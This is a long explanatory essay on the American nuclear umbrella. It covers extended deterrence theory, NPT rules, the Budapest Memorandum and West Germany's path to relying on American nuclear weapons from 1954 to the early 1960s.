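# The Nuclear Umbrella: How Germany, Japan and Italy Stay Secure Without Nuclear Weapons, and Whether Access to Advanced AI Could Work the Same Way

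## What is a nuclear umbrella, and which states live under one?

A nuclear umbrella is a promise by a state with nuclear weapons to defend a state without them, using those weapons if necessary. The United States has made such promises since the early 1950s. In *U.S. Extended Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Rühle, who spent three decades on NATO's staff, counts more than thirty countries that now rely on these promises. Germany, Italy and Japan are among the richest of them.

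Germany, Japan and Italy could all afford a nuclear arsenal. Only Poland separates Germany from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, and Japan faces Russia, China and North Korea across fairly narrow seas, though Italy's neighbourhood is calmer. None of the three has nuclear weapons, and no state has invaded any of them since 1945. This is a little odd, since one would expect a rich country with nuclear-armed rivals next door to want nuclear weapons too. The usual explanation is the American promise to defend them, which is vaguer on paper than its reputation suggests.

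### Deterrence on someone else's behalf

Deterrence means persuading an adversary that an attack would not be worthwhile. An attacker weighs what it hopes to win, and its chance of winning it, against the losses it expects. Deterrence by denial uses tanks, air defences and ready troops to make the attack likely to fail. Deterrence by punishment threatens losses so heavy that the attacker would end up worse off even if it took the territory.

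NATO, the alliance of the United States, Canada and most of Europe, relies on both denial and punishment. For denial, the Strategic Concept that its leaders adopted in Madrid committed them to keeping enough forces in place to "deny any potential adversary any possible opportunities for aggression" (NATO, 2022). For punishment, the allies said in the section on nuclear weapons that they could inflict harm that would "far outweigh the benefits" of attacking them.

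Nuclear weapons deter mostly by threatening punishment. Unlike a minefield, which works without any further decision, this threat requires someone to decide to retaliate after the attack has already happened, when retaliating may bring a terrible reply. Deterrence therefore depends heavily on credibility, meaning how likely others think it is that a state will carry out its threat or keep its promise.

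Extended deterrence is a threat to retaliate on behalf of another state, whereas ordinary deterrence protects the state that makes the threat. A nuclear umbrella is extended deterrence in which the retaliation may be nuclear. The state that gives the protection is called the patron, and the non-nuclear state that receives it is called the protected ally.

*Preventing the Nuclear Jungle* (Bradley, 2024) distinguishes extended deterrence, which is aimed at the enemy, from the effort to convince an ally that its patron will defend it. Bradley, an analyst at the American military command responsible for nuclear forces, points out that the ally is harder to convince than the enemy. An enemy may hold back because it cannot rule out a response, but an ally whose own cities are at stake wants more than the possibility of one. American officials tend to call the effort to convince allies "assurance",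 but diplomats also use that word for a weak kind of pledge, so "reassurance" is the safer term.

A security guarantee is a promise to help defend a state that comes under attack. Rühle thinks the phrase "nuclear guarantee" is a mistake because Washington and its allies have never defined their arrangement so categorically. On his account, the United States only refuses to rule out a nuclear response to an attack on an ally. If so, it has promised to help its allies but deliberately leaves open whether that help would include nuclear weapons.

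### The states under the umbrella

Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026* (2026), the most recent full count, lists 33 umbrella states. Of these, 32 rely on the United States and one, Belarus, relies on Russia.

| Patron | Form of the arrangement | Protected allies |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Through NATO | Canada; Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg; Italy, Spain, Portugal, Greece, Türkiye; Norway, Sweden, Denmark, Finland, Iceland; Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania; Poland, Czechia, Slovakia, Hungary, Romania, Bulgaria; Slovenia, Croatia, Montenegro, Albania, North Macedonia |
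| United States | Bilateral | Australia, Japan, South Korea |
| Russia | Bilateral | Belarus |

NATO also has 32 members, but they are not the same 32 states. Three of them (the United States, Britain and France) have their own nuclear weapons and so do not count as protected allies. The American total is made up of the other 29 members and the three Pacific allies.

Norwegian People's Aid favours a complete ban on nuclear weapons and regards the umbrella states as an obstacle to it, but its count of 32 such states does not seem to depend on that view. SIPRI (2023), the Stockholm peace research institute, also counted 32, assuming that Sweden would join NATO, as it did the following year. The inclusion of Belarus is more doubtful. Rühle leaves it out because the government in Minsk appears to have little say over the Russian weapons on its soil. His objection suggests that an ally is under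 an umbrella only if it takes part in the arrangement and could in principle decline it.

### Where the nuclear promise is

The nuclear umbrella is not set out in the alliances' founding treaties. NATO's *North Atlantic Treaty*, signed in 1949, does not contain the word "nuclear". Under Article 5, its members agree that an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America "shall be considered an attack against them all". Each member must then assist the victim by taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". Each government therefore decides for itself what assistance the situation calls for, and it carries out the treaty through its own constitutional procedures. Any member may also leave on a year's notice.

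The 1960 security treaty between the United States and Japan is looser still. In Article V, each country recognises that an attack on either of them "in the territories under the administration of Japan" would endanger its own security, and says that it will "act to meet the common danger" within the limits of its constitution. The geographical limit makes the duties unequal, since an attack on California would not oblige Japan to act under this article. This treaty does not mention nuclear weapons either.

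Governments make the nuclear promise in documents that carry political weight but are not treaties. NATO's main one is currently the 2022 Strategic Concept, in which the allies describe their strategic nuclear forces, "particularly those of the United States", as the "supreme guarantee" of their security. They say NATO's posture also relies on American nuclear weapons stationed in Europe and on aircraft that some allies contribute. They call the circumstances in which NATO might have to use nuclear weapons "extremely remote". NATO most recently restated the promise in April, in its *North Atlantic Council statement on the occasion of the 11th review conference* (2026): "As long as nuclear weapons exist, NATO will remain a nuclear alliance."

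In the Pacific, the promise is spread across joint declarations, ministerial meetings and defence reviews. Bradley collects several examples from 2023 of allies professing their reliance on the umbrella. In the Washington Declaration, South Korea expressed "full confidence" in the American commitments. Australia's defence review described American extended nuclear deterrence as the country's best protection against nuclear escalation. Japan's defence white paper records a meeting at which Japan told the United States that keeping nuclear deterrence credible mattered more than ever. The United States' 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of nuclear policy, affirmed that its commitments to allies would "remain strong and credible".

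The nuclear promise is probably easier to weaken because it is made in statements. A president who wanted to withdraw from the North Atlantic Treaty would have to give notice and wait a year, whereas an administration can weaken the nuclear promise by writing less about it. In the 2026 National Defense Strategy, for example, Creedon (2026), in *Extended Nuclear Deterrence*, found "very little about nuclear deterrence" and only a brief reference to extending it to NATO. Creedon, a former senior official of the agency that maintains the American warheads, concludes that the commitment to Europe survives, but she has to infer this from a subtle phrase about "more limited" American support and from a speech in which the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, reaffirmed it. Van Hooft (2026), in *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes*, reads the same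 strategy more confidently, as stating that the umbrella over NATO will continue. The strategy offers little reassurance if two specialists have to interpret it to learn whether the promise still stands.

A defence treaty alone does not put a state under the umbrella. The Philippines has had a mutual defence treaty with the United States since 1951, but it does not appear in the Norwegian count and has joined the treaty that bans nuclear weapons.

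### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty permits

The other important legal text is the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970. Every state belongs to it except India, Israel, Pakistan, South Sudan and, by the Norwegian count, North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003.

The NPT counts five of its members as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Article I bars them from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anybody, and from helping a non-nuclear state make or acquire them. Under Article II, all other members, including Germany, Italy and Japan, undertake not to receive such weapons or control over them, not to make or acquire them, and not to seek help in making them. In return, Article IV preserves their right to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes,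 and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for those purposes.

These articles prohibit having or controlling nuclear weapons, but they do not forbid a state to rely on another state's weapons for protection. A state can therefore comply with the treaty while being protected by a nuclear-armed ally. Article IV also permits reactors, enrichment plants and trained nuclear engineers for civilian purposes, though all of these would be useful to a weapons programme. A state that could build a bomb fairly quickly but has not done so has what specialists call nuclear latency. Van Hooft places both Japan and South Korea in that group.

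Some critics dispute whether the umbrella is compatible with the NPT. The sharpest dispute is over nuclear sharing, the NATO practice by which some allies host American bombs and provide aircraft to carry them. China and Russia argue that if Washington released the bombs to allied pilots in wartime, those allies would immediately become nuclear-armed states. NATO defends the practice on legal and historical grounds. Its representative at the NPT review conference in April stressed that the arrangements pre-date the treaty and were well known at the time (NATO, 2026).

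Governments also disagree about whether umbrella states should count as a separate category. At the previous review conference, in 2022, a draft of the final document referred to steps to reduce the role of nuclear weapons in "national and collective security doctrines". According to SIPRI, the United States and several allies resisted this because they saw it as creating a third category between nuclear and non-nuclear states, and the reference was dropped. In law, Germany and Japan are therefore non-nuclear states in the same sense as Ireland or Brazil.

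### Ukraine and the weaker kind of promise

Ukraine's case helps show how much a guarantee is worth, because Ukraine asked for one and received something less. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine was left with roughly 1,900 strategic warheads and between 2,650 and 4,200 tactical ones, according to Creedon. It agreed to give them up and join the NPT as a non-nuclear state. In return, on 5 December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain signed the *Memorandum on Security Assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994), commonly called the Budapest Memorandum.

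The Encyclopedia of Ukraine's *Budapest Memorandum* entry lists several commitments by the signatories. They would respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders, and would not use force, nuclear weapons or economic coercion against it. They would turn to the United Nations if Ukraine became a victim of aggression, and they would consult one another. Euromaidan Press (2014) specifies that the United Nations pledge concerned Security Council action in the event of a *nuclear* attack. Kazakhstan and Belarus received the same assurances in separate documents, according to the Blinken OSA Archivum's *Nuclear Disarmament and the Budapest Memorandum*.

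No signatory promised to fight for Ukraine. According to Euromaidan Press, Kyiv had wanted guarantees, but these would have amounted to an alliance, which none of the powers was prepared to enter. Ukraine instead got assurances, which are promises by other states about how they will behave, and an undertaking to raise the alarm in certain circumstances. Such promises are flawed if the state most likely to attack is one of those making them.

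In 2014 Russia seized Crimea and moved into parts of the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine. In February 2022 it launched a full-scale invasion. Analysts at Harvard's Belfer Center say Russia breached its pledges, and that conclusion is hard to dispute. The United States and Britain, the other two signatories, sent weapons and money but no troops to fight. They broke no promise, because they had never promised to send troops. The Security Council could not have done much either, since Russia has a veto there.

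Ukraine's experience shows that an assurance may offer little protection against a determined neighbour. It does not show that a guarantee would have worked, because Ukraine never had one. Finland and Sweden nevertheless decided that they wanted a guarantee. Both had stayed outside NATO throughout the Cold War, but they applied to join within months of Russia's 2022 invasion and are now covered by the nuclear umbrella.

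### Three things "secure" can mean

People who call Germany, Japan or Italy secure under the umbrella may be making any of three claims, and the evidence for one may have very little bearing on the others.

The simplest claim about a nuclear umbrella is that nobody attacks the protected ally. The record so far fits this claim, though a long peace can have many causes.

Another, stricter standard is that nobody coerces the ally, since a state can escape invasion and still give way to threats. Creedon notes that Russia has threatened NATO members with nuclear attack, particularly those that once belonged to the Soviet bloc. The umbrella evidently does not stop rivals from making threats, so this standard depends on whether allies change their policies in response. Pressure can also come from the patron. Van Hooft counts the Trump administration's threat to annex Greenland, a territory of Denmark,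 among the things that have damaged American credibility. Denmark is under the American umbrella, but that gives it little protection against pressure from the United States.

The remaining claim, that the ally does not need a bomb of its own, is a judgement each ally makes for itself, and it can change while everything else stays the same. According to van Hooft, West Germany, Italy and Japan all considered or began nuclear weapons programmes between the 1950s and the 1970s. Norwegian People's Aid reports that talk of acquiring nuclear weapons picked up again in Germany and Japan in 2025 and early 2026. In 2023 South Korea's government endorsed the Washington Declaration's statement of "full confidence", and in the same year its president, Yoon Suk Yeol, suggested that the country might have to build nuclear weapons.

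## Why would anyone believe a promise to risk nuclear war for an ally?

For most of NATO's first decade, the United States could promise to defend Europe with nuclear weapons without putting many of its own cities at risk. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, but Soviet weapons could not reliably reach the United States until the country built a missile force in the late 1950s (US-Korea Institute, 2011). After that, a president who retaliated for an attack on Hamburg had to expect to lose American cities. The wording of the promise stayed much the same, but keeping it had become far more dangerous, and some allies began to wonder whether any president would keep it.

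### The doubt

In "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Thomas Schelling distinguished threats that people readily believe from threats that a government has to work to make believable. The national border roughly divides the two. Nobody doubted that federal troops would defend California, he wrote, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that American missiles would strike Russia if Russia attacked France. People expect a country to fight for its own territory even when the fight looks hopeless, but fighting for another country's territory is a matter of policy, which a government may change when its ally is attacked.

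American policy in the 1950s made the problem worse. In 1954 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles announced a strategy of "massive retaliation", which threatened general nuclear war in response to even minor aggression against an ally. Critics complained that this would leave Washington to choose between suicide and surrender (Reiter 2025, *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*). An enemy that expected Washington to surrender would have little reason to hold back.

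French president Charles de Gaulle told John F. Kennedy in Paris in 1961 that he expected the United States to use nuclear weapons only if it felt its own territory was directly threatened. He expected the same of the Soviet Union, and of France once it had a usable arsenal. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1961), he argued that NATO's military organisation dated from a time when the United States had a practical monopoly of nuclear weapons, but now each superpower could destroy the other. The better-known version of his doubt, whether the United States would "trade New York for Paris", comes from a State Department memorandum that the defence website War on the Rocks quotes.

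Kennedy replied that losing Europe's people and resources to the enemy would mean certain defeat for the United States, so defending Europe was the same as defending America. De Gaulle said politely that he believed him, but asked how anyone could be certain and at what moment the United States would use the weapons. He added that he would not know either if he were president.

Kennedy also pointed to the Korean War, which the United States had entered without hesitating, but the example supports him less than he suggested. Schelling observed that in May 1950, a month before the North invaded, nobody could confidently have guessed what the United States would do, and that the Secretary of State had left South Korea out when describing the American defence perimeter. The United States fought for a country it had not clearly promised to defend. That may reassure allies that have a promise,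 but American willingness to fight did not prevent the war.

Kennedy had a better reply, which was to ask how France, once it had nuclear weapons, would persuade the Germans that it would use them on Germany's behalf. De Gaulle answered that the Rhine is much narrower than the Atlantic, but being closer to Germany does not settle whether France would risk nuclear war for it. The French general Pierre Gallois went further, arguing that no state can guarantee another against nuclear blackmail and that every leading state therefore needs its own bomb, according to a summary in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

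The argument returned this summer when Jennifer Lind and Daryl Press, two American analysts, wrote that it no longer makes sense for the United States to wage a major nuclear war on behalf of distant allies. Rühle disagrees and thinks the question about trading cities is badly put. Any president would have to answer no, since his first duty is to his own country, but in Rühle's reading the promise was never that categorical.

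### Five per cent for the enemy, ninety-five for the ally

Denis Healey, a British defence minister in the 1960s, used to say that five per cent credibility was enough to deter the Russians, but the Europeans needed ninety-five per cent to feel reassured. *Minimum Deterrence and the Assurance of Allies* takes the remark from his memoirs. Simple arithmetic can produce these figures.

Suppose that an attacker gains 1 if nobody opposes it and loses 19 if the patron retaliates, which happens with probability p. It attacks only if its expected gain, 1 − p, is greater than its expected loss, 19p, and this is true only when p is below 5%. Even a small chance of retaliation can therefore deter the attacker, because the possible loss is so much larger than the possible gain.

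The ally makes a different calculation, because it is deciding whether to build its own arsenal. Suppose it sees a 20% chance of a crisis in which it would lose 100 if nobody defended it. If it believes its protector would defend it with probability p, its expected loss is 20 × (1 − p). Suppose also that an arsenal of its own would cost 1 and remove the danger entirely. It then builds the arsenal if 20 × (1 − p) is greater than 1, which means if p is below 95%.

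| Chance that the patron retaliates | Attacker's expected gain from attacking | Ally's expected loss without its own arsenal | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | +0.6 | 19.6 | The enemy attacks, and the ally wants a bomb |
| 10% | −1 | 18 | The enemy holds back, but the ally still wants a bomb |
| 50% | −9 | 10 | The enemy holds back, but the ally still wants a bomb |
| 97% | −18.4 | 0.6 | The enemy holds back, and the ally does without a bomb |

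The example assumes that the ally keeps seeing a 20% chance of a crisis however high p rises. At 10% the enemy has already decided not to attack, so an ally that knew this would have nothing to fear and would not need an arsenal. But the ally is unsure of the enemy's calculations, and it can reasonably worry that the enemy wants the prize more than anyone supposes or underestimates p. The assumption still probably exaggerates the gap, since most allies would take at least some comfort from a stronger deterrent.

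The thresholds also change with the inputs. If the money, diplomatic damage and patron's anger that come with an arsenal added up to 5 instead of 1, the ally would do without one at any p above 75%. A patron can therefore keep an ally non-nuclear by raising that total or by making a crisis seem less likely. Most of the theory, however, is about how to raise p.

### Treaties and spending

In a crisis, a president weighs the consequences of backing down against those of going ahead. One way to raise p is to make backing down worse for the president. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) calls this tying hands. A leader makes a commitment so publicly that voters at home will punish him if he abandons it.

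Retreat can also damage a country's credibility with its other allies and enemies. Schelling thought this was the main reason for many American commitments, since the Soviets would not believe the United States would react in one place if it had failed to react in another. He interpreted the Formosa resolution of 1955, in which Congress backed the defence of Taiwan, as a public ritual that deepened the American obligation as well as announcing it. He added that Congress could not do this for every small territory without making such resolutions less convincing.

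Reiter, a political scientist, believes that leaders write loopholes into alliance treaties because they fear having to fight what he calls "the wrong war". He finds flexible wording in every alliance since 1945, and no clear violations. The lack of violations is less impressive because such flexible treaties are hard to violate. NATO's Article 5 fits his description, since it lets each member choose its own response.

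Article 5's loose wording gives a president a legal excuse to stay out of a war, but voters may not accept it. Few have read the article, and many probably believe that it obliges the United States to fight. Schelling doubted that the text mattered much. He expected most of the American commitment to survive even if the NATO treaty lapsed, because the United States could not let the Soviets overrun West Germany. If he was right, the promise was believable mainly because of American interests, and the treaty only added to its credibility.

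Fearon's alternative to tying hands was sinking costs, which means spending heavily in advance, for instance by mobilising troops. A patron that was bluffing would be reluctant to spend the money, so observers can infer from the spending that the patron cares about the ally. The size of the American arsenal is an example. Rühle points out that the United States has kept more nuclear weapons than it would need to deter attacks on itself alone.

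Money already spent on bases in Germany, however, does not change a president's choice about whether to risk Chicago in a crisis. Fearon therefore expected leaders to prefer tying their hands where they could. Reiter thinks they prefer to spend, because spending leaves them free to stay out. Slantchev argues that military moves do both at once. Keeping an army abroad is expensive, and its presence also makes it harder to abandon the ally. In *Signaling Alliance Commitments* (2014), Fuhrmann and Sechser tested the two ideas statistically, and their results bear on whether the umbrella prevents attacks.

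### Troops in the line of fire

A tripwire is a force too small to stop an attack, stationed where an attack would kill its members. Schelling's example was the garrison of about 7,000 American soldiers in West Berlin, a Western enclave deep inside East Germany. They could not have held the city against the Soviet army. "Bluntly, they can die," he wrote. A president might have hesitated to defend a foreign city, but he would find it very hard to do nothing when he had to answer to the public for thousands of dead Americans. The Soviets could foresee this, so they had a reason not to attack.

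Kennedy used the same reasoning with de Gaulle. According to the State Department record, he explained that American troops were in Europe partly to make the Soviets understand that any attack on the allies would be "physically and automatically" an attack on the United States.

Reiter doubts that governments expect the deaths of a small contingent to set off a larger war. He also argues that Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy did not send small forces to Europe in order to tie their own hands. Kennedy's remark is some evidence against the second claim, but it is not decisive, because he was talking about an army of several divisions, and a president trying to calm an ally may say more than he believes.

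A bigger gap in the logic is that the deaths of American soldiers would make the United States likely to fight, but would leave open whether it would use nuclear weapons. The tripwire also protects only the ground where the troops are. When East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961, Western troops held the western sectors, but the West's commitment to the city as a whole was vague. The West chose a lenient reading of its obligations over a strict one and left the wall standing. Schelling suspected that the Soviets had expected this.

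### Leaving something to chance

Schelling also argued that the risk of nuclear war can deter even if nobody would deliberately choose it. Once troops are fighting, a commander may misread an order, or each side may answer the other's last move with a slightly larger one until neither government is in control. On his account, the United States threatened in Berlin "to initiate a process that may quickly get out of hand". He called this "the threat that leaves something to chance".

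A threat to run a small risk of nuclear war might work even when a plain threat of war would not. Suppose that each side would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war, that the patron values the ally at 50, and that the attacker values the conquest at 10. No sane president would accept a loss of 1,000 to save 50, so a plain threat of war is a bluff. But he might accept a 3% risk of war, because his average loss would be 30, which is less than the 50 he would lose by backing down. The attacker would face the same average loss for a prize worth only 10, so it should give way first.

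The result depends on the patron caring more about the ally than the attacker does. If the conquest were worth 80 to the attacker, the attacker could tolerate a higher risk than the patron and would probably win the contest. De Gaulle's doubt was largely about whether Americans cared enough about Paris.

Reiter rejects all of this. He finds that wars have almost never started by accident since 1945, that states do not deliberately create the risk of accidental war, and that the Berlin and Cuban crises were much less dangerous than most people think. The lack of accidental wars is weaker evidence than it seems, because even if every crisis carried a 1% risk of nuclear war, twenty crises would pass without one about 82% of the time. Reiter also finds that fear of an accident has almost never made an opponent back down. This is harder to answer, because Schelling's method depends on that fear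 to make opponents back down, whether or not an accident ever happens.

Even if the method works, it deters enemies better than it reassures allies. A 3% chance of catastrophe may be enough to stop an attack, but it is little comfort to people in Germany or the Netherlands, where the catastrophe would very likely begin.

### Smaller nuclear steps

A patron can also plan a smaller first use of nuclear weapons. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, set out a strategy of "flexible response" in 1962, and NATO adopted a version of it in 1967. The alliance would meet an attack with conventional forces if it could. If those failed, it might use a limited number of nuclear weapons, with an all-out strike as the last resort. A president who would never order an all-out strike over a battle in Germany might still order a limited one, so the threat would be easier to believe.

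De Gaulle saw this as a retreat. If the Americans intended to raise the threshold for using nuclear weapons, he told Kennedy, they must have decided not to use them in some cases, and Europeans did not know which. He also feared that battlefield weapons would devastate western and central Europe while the Soviet Union and the United States escaped unharmed. Kennedy answered that the purpose was to control the weapons. Some American companies and battalions had them, so a local incident over Berlin might set off a nuclear war that Washington did not want. He said stronger conventional forces would reduce that danger without weakening the American commitment.

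De Gaulle's objections are not entirely consistent, because he also said that a war with small nuclear weapons would probably turn into a war with large ones. If so, the superpowers could not count on being spared, and the Soviets had good reason to fear the use of even one small nuclear weapon.

Schelling had a different worry about flexibility. The Pentagon wanted as many options as possible, but he thought some were an embarrassment because an enemy may see them as ways for Washington to get out of its commitment. In his view, deterrence usually fails when someone spots a way out that Washington has forgotten to close. By that reasoning, a president with several mild responses available may look more likely to choose one and stop there.

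Some American specialists now have the opposite concern. Gasser (2025), in *Toward a New Strategic Approach to U.S. Extended Nuclear Deterrence*, lists a lack of limited nuclear response options among the gaps that Washington and its allies should address, and suggests that Britain or France might provide additional systems in Europe. Gasser, a former adviser to the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, is particularly worried about Russia, which plans to use a few nuclear weapons to coerce its opponents during a war. Having only a very large response to such an enemy may be worse than having too many small ones.

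### Limiting the damage at home

A president would also find it easier to keep his promise if he expected to lose less by doing so. American missiles might destroy many of the enemy's weapons before they were launched, and missile defences might intercept some of the rest. In the example with the 3% risk, cutting the patron's loss in a nuclear war from 1,000 to 500 would raise the largest risk worth taking for an ally valued at 50 from 5% to 10%.

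Some allies do seem to care about the details of the arsenal. *Minimum Deterrence and the Assurance of Allies* cites a congressional commission's 2009 report. One "particularly important ally" had told the commission privately that the umbrella's credibility depended on specific American capabilities, including the ability to threaten a wide variety of targets and to deploy forces either visibly or by stealth.

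An enemy is likely to respond if its deterrent is losing value, for example by building more missiles or hiding them better. If it fears losing its weapons on the ground, it may also be tempted to fire early in a crisis, which would make the umbrella more dangerous for everyone under it. The problem is growing because China is expanding its arsenal quickly. Gasser estimates that China had more than 600 operational warheads in 2024 and will probably have more than 1,000 deliverable ones by 2030, and the United States would have to deal with Russia at the same time.

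Defenders of these forces can rightly reply that the protection need not be complete, because a president who expects to lose five cities is in a different position from one who expects to lose fifty. But losing five would still be the worst day in American history, and it is hard to believe that a president would find the decision easy.

### Abandonment and entrapment

An ally may also fear that its patron will be too willing to fight. In the 1980s, the political scientist Glenn Snyder called the two fears abandonment, where the patron stays away when the ally needs it, and entrapment, where the patron drags the ally into a war over something the ally does not care about. Snyder argued that easing one fear tends to make the other worse. An ally that ties itself closely to its patron is less likely to face an enemy alone but more likely to become involved in the patron's quarrels.

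De Gaulle expressed something like both fears in a single conversation. He was afraid that Washington would hold back its nuclear weapons, and also that it would use small ones all over Europe. No single value of p could have satisfied him, because an ally wants p to be high if an enemy invades and low in a quarrel it would rather settle.

The historian Michael Howard argued in 1982 that a strategy of deterrence has to be credible to allied leaders and also acceptable to their peoples, who must feel that the benefits of defence outweigh its burdens. A patron could therefore convince an allied government that it would certainly fight and, by doing so, frighten that government's voters.

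Patrons also worry about entrapment. In the 1950s Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist leader on Taiwan, moved a large part of his best troops to Quemoy, a small island just off mainland China. The troops would have been very hard to evacuate under fire, so if the island were attacked, Washington would have had to rescue them or watch its ally lose much of its army. Schelling suspected that American officials would have been happier if the Communists had taken the island in 1949. By 1958 those officials felt unable to give it up under pressure. Treaty loopholes like those Reiter describes help protect a patron from this kind of trap, but an ally may see them as evidence that it could be abandoned.

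## How did West Germany come to depend on American nuclear weapons?

West Germany had good reason for both of Snyder's fears. It bordered the Soviet bloc, so it would have been the first to suffer if the Americans had stayed out of a war, and the main battlefield if they had fought one with nuclear weapons. Its governments nevertheless gave up one nuclear option after another between 1954 and 1990, usually getting something in return, though not always what they had hoped for.

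### The pledge of 1954

By the early 1950s the Western powers wanted German soldiers to help defend Europe, but few of Germany's neighbours wanted a German army so soon after the war. Their first answer was the European Defence Community, a plan for a joint European army. A British minister explained to Parliament that the plan would have let "strategically exposed areas" such as West Germany make atomic weapons only if the Community's council agreed unanimously (Hansard, 1954). The French parliament rejected the plan in August 1954, so the restriction never took effect.

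Nine governments met in London that autumn to find a replacement. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer offered to renounce the manufacture of atomic, biological and chemical weapons. The other governments recorded his promise in the *Protocol Modifying and Completing the Brussels Treaty* (1954, online copy at GHDI), in which West Germany agreed "not to manufacture in its territory" any of these weapons and accepted inspections.

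Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, told the House of Commons that nobody had asked Adenauer for this and that it was "a voluntary act" (Hansard (1954)). This was only partly true, because the other parliaments were unlikely to accept a German army without limits. West Germany became sovereign and joined NATO. The Western powers also accepted an obligation to support German unification (Krieger (1995)).

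The promise barred West Germany from making nuclear weapons but not from owning or using them, and it exempted equipment for civilian research and industry. It also covered only manufacture "in its territory", which on its face allowed West Germany to make bombs abroad or import them. British officials examined this gap in a later paper, now at the National Security Archive, a Washington institute that collects declassified documents. Adenauer had not limited his offer this way when he spoke at the conference. A drafting group added that phrase, and the officials could find no record of why.

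They did not think the gap mattered much, because West Germany would have needed unanimous consent in NATO or in the Western European Union, the body that supervised the pledge, before its forces could receive nuclear weapons from abroad. Within three years, however, France proposed a project that would have used the gap.

### Carte Blanche and the American warheads

American short-range nuclear weapons began to arrive in West Germany in 1954, and in June 1955 NATO rehearsed their use in an air exercise called Carte Blanche. According to *Air Defender 23 and its predecessors*, a short history by the German armed forces, more than 3,000 aircraft flew 12,347 sorties, and their crews simulated dropping 300 atomic bombs in two days.

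The National Interest's *A War Game Was NATO's First Glimpse Into How a Nuclear War Would Be Hell* puts the theoretical toll in Germany at 1.7 million dead and 3.5 million wounded. NCAP, an archive of aerial photographs, gives 4.5 million civilian casualties. The estimates may count different things, but either would have been catastrophic for the country NATO was supposed to protect.

The exercise shocked West Germans. It also came at an awkward time for Adenauer, who was about to create an army that might have little to do in such a war. He still wanted Germany to be involved with nuclear weapons, because if NATO was going to fight a nuclear war on German soil anyway, Bonn needed a say in how it did so. In Krieger's account, Adenauer's government sought a role in setting NATO's nuclear strategy and in the nuclear sharing that the Eisenhower administration was offering.

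In April 1957 Adenauer described tactical nuclear weapons as little more than a development of artillery. Eighteen leading nuclear scientists replied that they would take no part in making, testing or using nuclear weapons. Several of them had worked on the Nazi uranium project, and some later said that they had never intended to build a bomb, which Krieger calls a myth. British intelligence secretly recorded the captured scientists in 1945, and some of the younger ones admitted that they had aimed to build one.

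Despite the protest, Adenauer won an absolute majority that September, and in December NATO approved the sharing policy. In March 1958 the Bundestag, West Germany's parliament, debated for several days whether the new army should have nuclear-capable weapons. Helmut Schmidt, a young Social Democrat, compared the decision with the Enabling Act of 1933, which had given Hitler dictatorial powers. But Adenauer's majority voted on 25 March to equip the army with the most modern weapons. In April his defence minister, Franz Josef Strauß, went to Washington to order the first nuclear launchers.

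West Germany would own the launchers and the United States would keep the warheads. Eisenhower also had no objection to West Germany acquiring nuclear weapons itself, on the principle of "one main enemy at a time", according to the Wilson Center's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question*, a collection of declassified records. In *A Constructed Peace* (1999), the historian Marc Trachtenberg argued that Eisenhower wanted the Europeans to be able to defend themselves with nuclear weapons so that American troops could eventually go home. If he was right, West Germany's dependence on the United States was not yet settled American policy.

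### The secret project with France and Italy

While West Germany was negotiating with the United States, it was also talking to France. In 1957 France secretly proposed that the two countries develop and produce nuclear warheads together, and Italy joined the project. Krieger notes that this would have been legal despite the 1954 pledge, provided the weapons were built outside West Germany. By April 1958 the three defence ministers had agreed to share the cost of a uranium enrichment plant in France, with France and West Germany each paying 45 per cent and Italy 10 per cent.

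Two events help explain the timing. In 1956 the United States had forced Britain and France to abandon their attack on Egypt over the Suez Canal, and in October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to America. Badalassi and Gloriant, in *France, Germany, and Nuclear Deterrence*, find that France and West Germany drew closer on strategy whenever the American guarantee looked weaker. In their account, this was the two countries' only joint project to produce nuclear weapons.

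The three governments kept their cooperation only partly secret. In August 1957 Isenbergh (1957), an atomic energy specialist at an American embassy, was already sending papers to Washington about Franco-German work on "advanced weapons". On 12 February 1958 an Italian representative told the Western European Union's council that the three would produce armaments together. The French ambassador Chauvel (1958) reported in *Telegram from Jean Chauvel to Christian Pineau* that his British colleague wanted to know which arms the agreement covered and whether there were other agreements.

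De Gaulle returned to power in June 1958 and stopped the nuclear part of the project that summer, probably because he wanted a force that France alone controlled. He later told Kennedy that a country would use nuclear weapons only to defend its own territory. On that view, a bomb shared by three countries would be of little use to any of them. In a document published by the Wilson Center, Francis Perrin, the head scientist of the French atomic programme, later described refusing to help any other country make nuclear weapons as France's "constant policy since 1958".

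The archive's summary of a memorandum from Italy's Ministry of Defense (1960) appears to conflict with this account. It describes the three countries as still pursuing "co-owned nuclear weapons" two years after de Gaulle had stopped the work. The three had also agreed to cooperate on other armaments, and the summary may refer to those by mistake.

Historians still disagree about how much West German leaders wanted a bomb. Krieger believes that they never sought an independent arsenal and could never have had one, although they might have accepted weapons within a European or NATO force. In 1962 the American embassy in Bonn likewise found no deliberate intention to start a weapons programme, but it thought some German leaders kept the possibility "at back of their minds". These judgements are compatible, because Adenauer could keep the option open without intending to use it, especially if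 he might later trade it for something.

### A fleet that nobody could fire alone

Kennedy worried much more than Eisenhower had that West Germany would want to follow France, which had tested its first nuclear bomb in 1960. In response, his administration backed the Multilateral Force (MLF), a nuclear fleet that NATO countries would own together. He told the Soviet foreign minister that one purpose of the force was to make it harder for West Germany to demand a national arsenal.

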